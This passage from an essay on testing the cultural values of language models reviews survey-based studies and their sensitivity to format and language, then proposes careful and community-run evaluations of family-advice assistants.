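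Both results could be correct, because "community" can mean different things. A model can favour the public good while giving little weight to family loyalty. It may recommend that a factory owner pay for a filter for the town's sake, and still recommend that the user take the job abroad. In one of Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife, and a model that puts truth first will not help her protect him.

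The tasks also differed, since Yuan and colleagues' models chose between two ready-made actions for a character in a story, while Jeripity Venkata's wrote advice to a user. Yuan and colleagues did not ask people the questions they gave the models. If 90 per cent of Nigerians would have put the community first, a model that did so 72 per cent of the time would be individualist by Nigerian standards.

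*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) did find a difference between Chinese and Western models. Segerer gave Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which asked each model how similar it was to the people in 40 short descriptions. All three models rated concern for others highly, but DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the other two did. This might reflect Chinese culture, or the difference may lie in how the models describe themselves. DeepSeek often explained that an AI has no ambitions, while Gemini found some resemblance between a person's success and its own usefulness. Despite its low ratings, DeepSeek might therefore still encourage an ambitious user.

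### When the format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether such tests measure a stable property of a model. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester could therefore conclude that a model resembled a different country just because the answers were listed in reverse order.

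Leaving out a neutral answer can have an even larger effect. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, it ranked some above others if there was no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time it was offered. The forced choices may still reveal a slight leaning that would matter in a task with no neutral option, but they are poor evidence that the model has a firm ranking.

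They also found that a few cultural dimensions are a poor guide to the rest, for people as well as for models. A model that resembles Swedes on religion may not resemble them on family duty. Instructing models to answer like people from a particular country worked badly. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers differed from people's almost twice as much as people's answers differed between countries.

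Khan and colleagues don't conclude that measuring cultural alignment is impossible, and the models they tested are no longer current. Haslett, Wightman and Jeripity Venkata used different questions and methods and still found broadly Western leanings, so it is unlikely that one odd format produced all of these results. Their exact figures are less trustworthy, and none of these studies can support fine distinctions, such as a claim that a model's values are slightly more Danish than Dutch.

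### What a careful tester adds

A tester can start by writing each question in several ways, reversing the order of the answers, and including a neutral option in some versions. If the model's answers vary more between versions than people's answers vary between countries, the tester should not say which country the model is closest to. Wording affects people's answers too. *LKValues* (2026) found that many respondents in Sri Lanka rated "political freedom" as not very important when asked about it directly, but supported the same idea when it came up in a concrete situation. A model that endorsed the term might therefore seem further from Sri Lankans' views than it was.

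Testing in other languages needs similar care. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT gave more interdependent answers in Chinese and more independent ones in English. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes that the language of a prompt reveals a model's cultural tendencies. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that a political difference between answers in two languages could shrink or reverse when the topic changed. Jeripity Venkata found that using the user's own language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist. A tester should therefore vary language and country separately, for example by asking in Arabic on behalf of users in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Native speakers should check the translations.

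Open-ended tasks are closer to what users do. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model first rates whether advice in a situation should encourage each of ten values, then writes the advice twice, once immediately and once after reasoning in four steps. For the user with the job offer, a tester could see whether a model that rates tradition as worth encouraging mentions the grandmother's needs in its advice. People from the countries concerned should judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Jeripity Venkata's two AI judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575.

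Repeated runs are necessary because a model may give different answers to the same question. Twenty runs are enough to reveal a strong leaning but not to measure precisely how often the model gives each answer. If a model picks an answer 60 per cent of the time, 20 runs could easily show anything from 40 to 80 per cent, while 200 runs would usually show between 53 and 67 per cent. Wedgwood and colleagues collected 21,008 answers, but only one for each combination of question, model, framing, language and country.

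The tester should also report refusals. Wightman and colleagues compared models only on questions that all of them answered, which excluded eight questions, most of them about controversial subjects or particular institutions. Values may differ most on those subjects. Khan and colleagues recommend publishing the plan before the test, so that nobody can try ten formats and report only the most striking result.

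### What a survey cannot show

Even a perfect result on a survey-based test would not show whether the developer's method allows for another conception of the person. Survey researchers usually interview people one at a time, offer them fixed answers, and count each answer separately, and developers collect preferences for training in much the same way. The test cannot detect what both procedures leave out, such as a decision that a family reaches together.

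A model that matches Nigerian answers on every question about family duty might still treat the user's mother as an outside influence on a private choice. A tester could check for this with two versions of the grandmother conversation. In one, the user has decided alone to stay. In the other, the user wanted to leave, but the family talked for a week and agreed on a plan in which the user stays for a year. An assistant that treats every such agreement as pressure makes little allowance for a relational view of the person, while one that never asks whether the user could have refused does too little to protect the user.

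This would test only the assistant's behaviour, so somebody would still have to inspect how the developer trained it. An inspector could ask whether annotators could submit a joint judgment, say that two options were incomparable, or object to the question. If they could do none of these, the assistant may have picked up a relational way of talking from its training text, but the people who judged its replies had no way to correct it.

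### Tests run by communities

Outsiders can miss what matters to the people who will use a system. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a way of evaluating health chatbots in India. Civil society organisations and users help decide what the test covers and how to score the replies. Carers, older people and migrants could supply the conversations for a similar test of family advice.

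The participants should agree on what counts as passing before they see any results. An overall average is not enough, because it can hide one group's disapproval. Suppose 80 older people and 20 daughters each judge the same replies, and the older people accept 95 per cent of them but the daughters only 40 per cent. Overall acceptance is 84 per cent, so the assistant would pass an overall threshold of 80 per cent but fail if each group had to accept 80 per cent. The reviewers should score the replies privately before discussing them.

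Some failures should block a release even if the system's average score is good, as a single kind of spelling error did at Te Hiku Media. A community might decide that an assistant must never advise a user to hide a diagnosis from the grandmother, or tell a woman to give up her job without asking who else could provide care. Even if a test of 300 conversations finds no such reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. That would mean 10,000 bad replies in a million conversations, so the community also needs a way to report problems after release.

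Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe for understanding models, and warn against indiscriminately optimising for it as a benchmark. A community's test needs the same caution, because an assistant trained on the published conversations may learn to pass without improving in other conversations. The community should therefore keep some conversations secret, replace them regularly, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. It also needs the developer to agree to delay or withdraw any version that fails, because without that agreement the community can only give advice.
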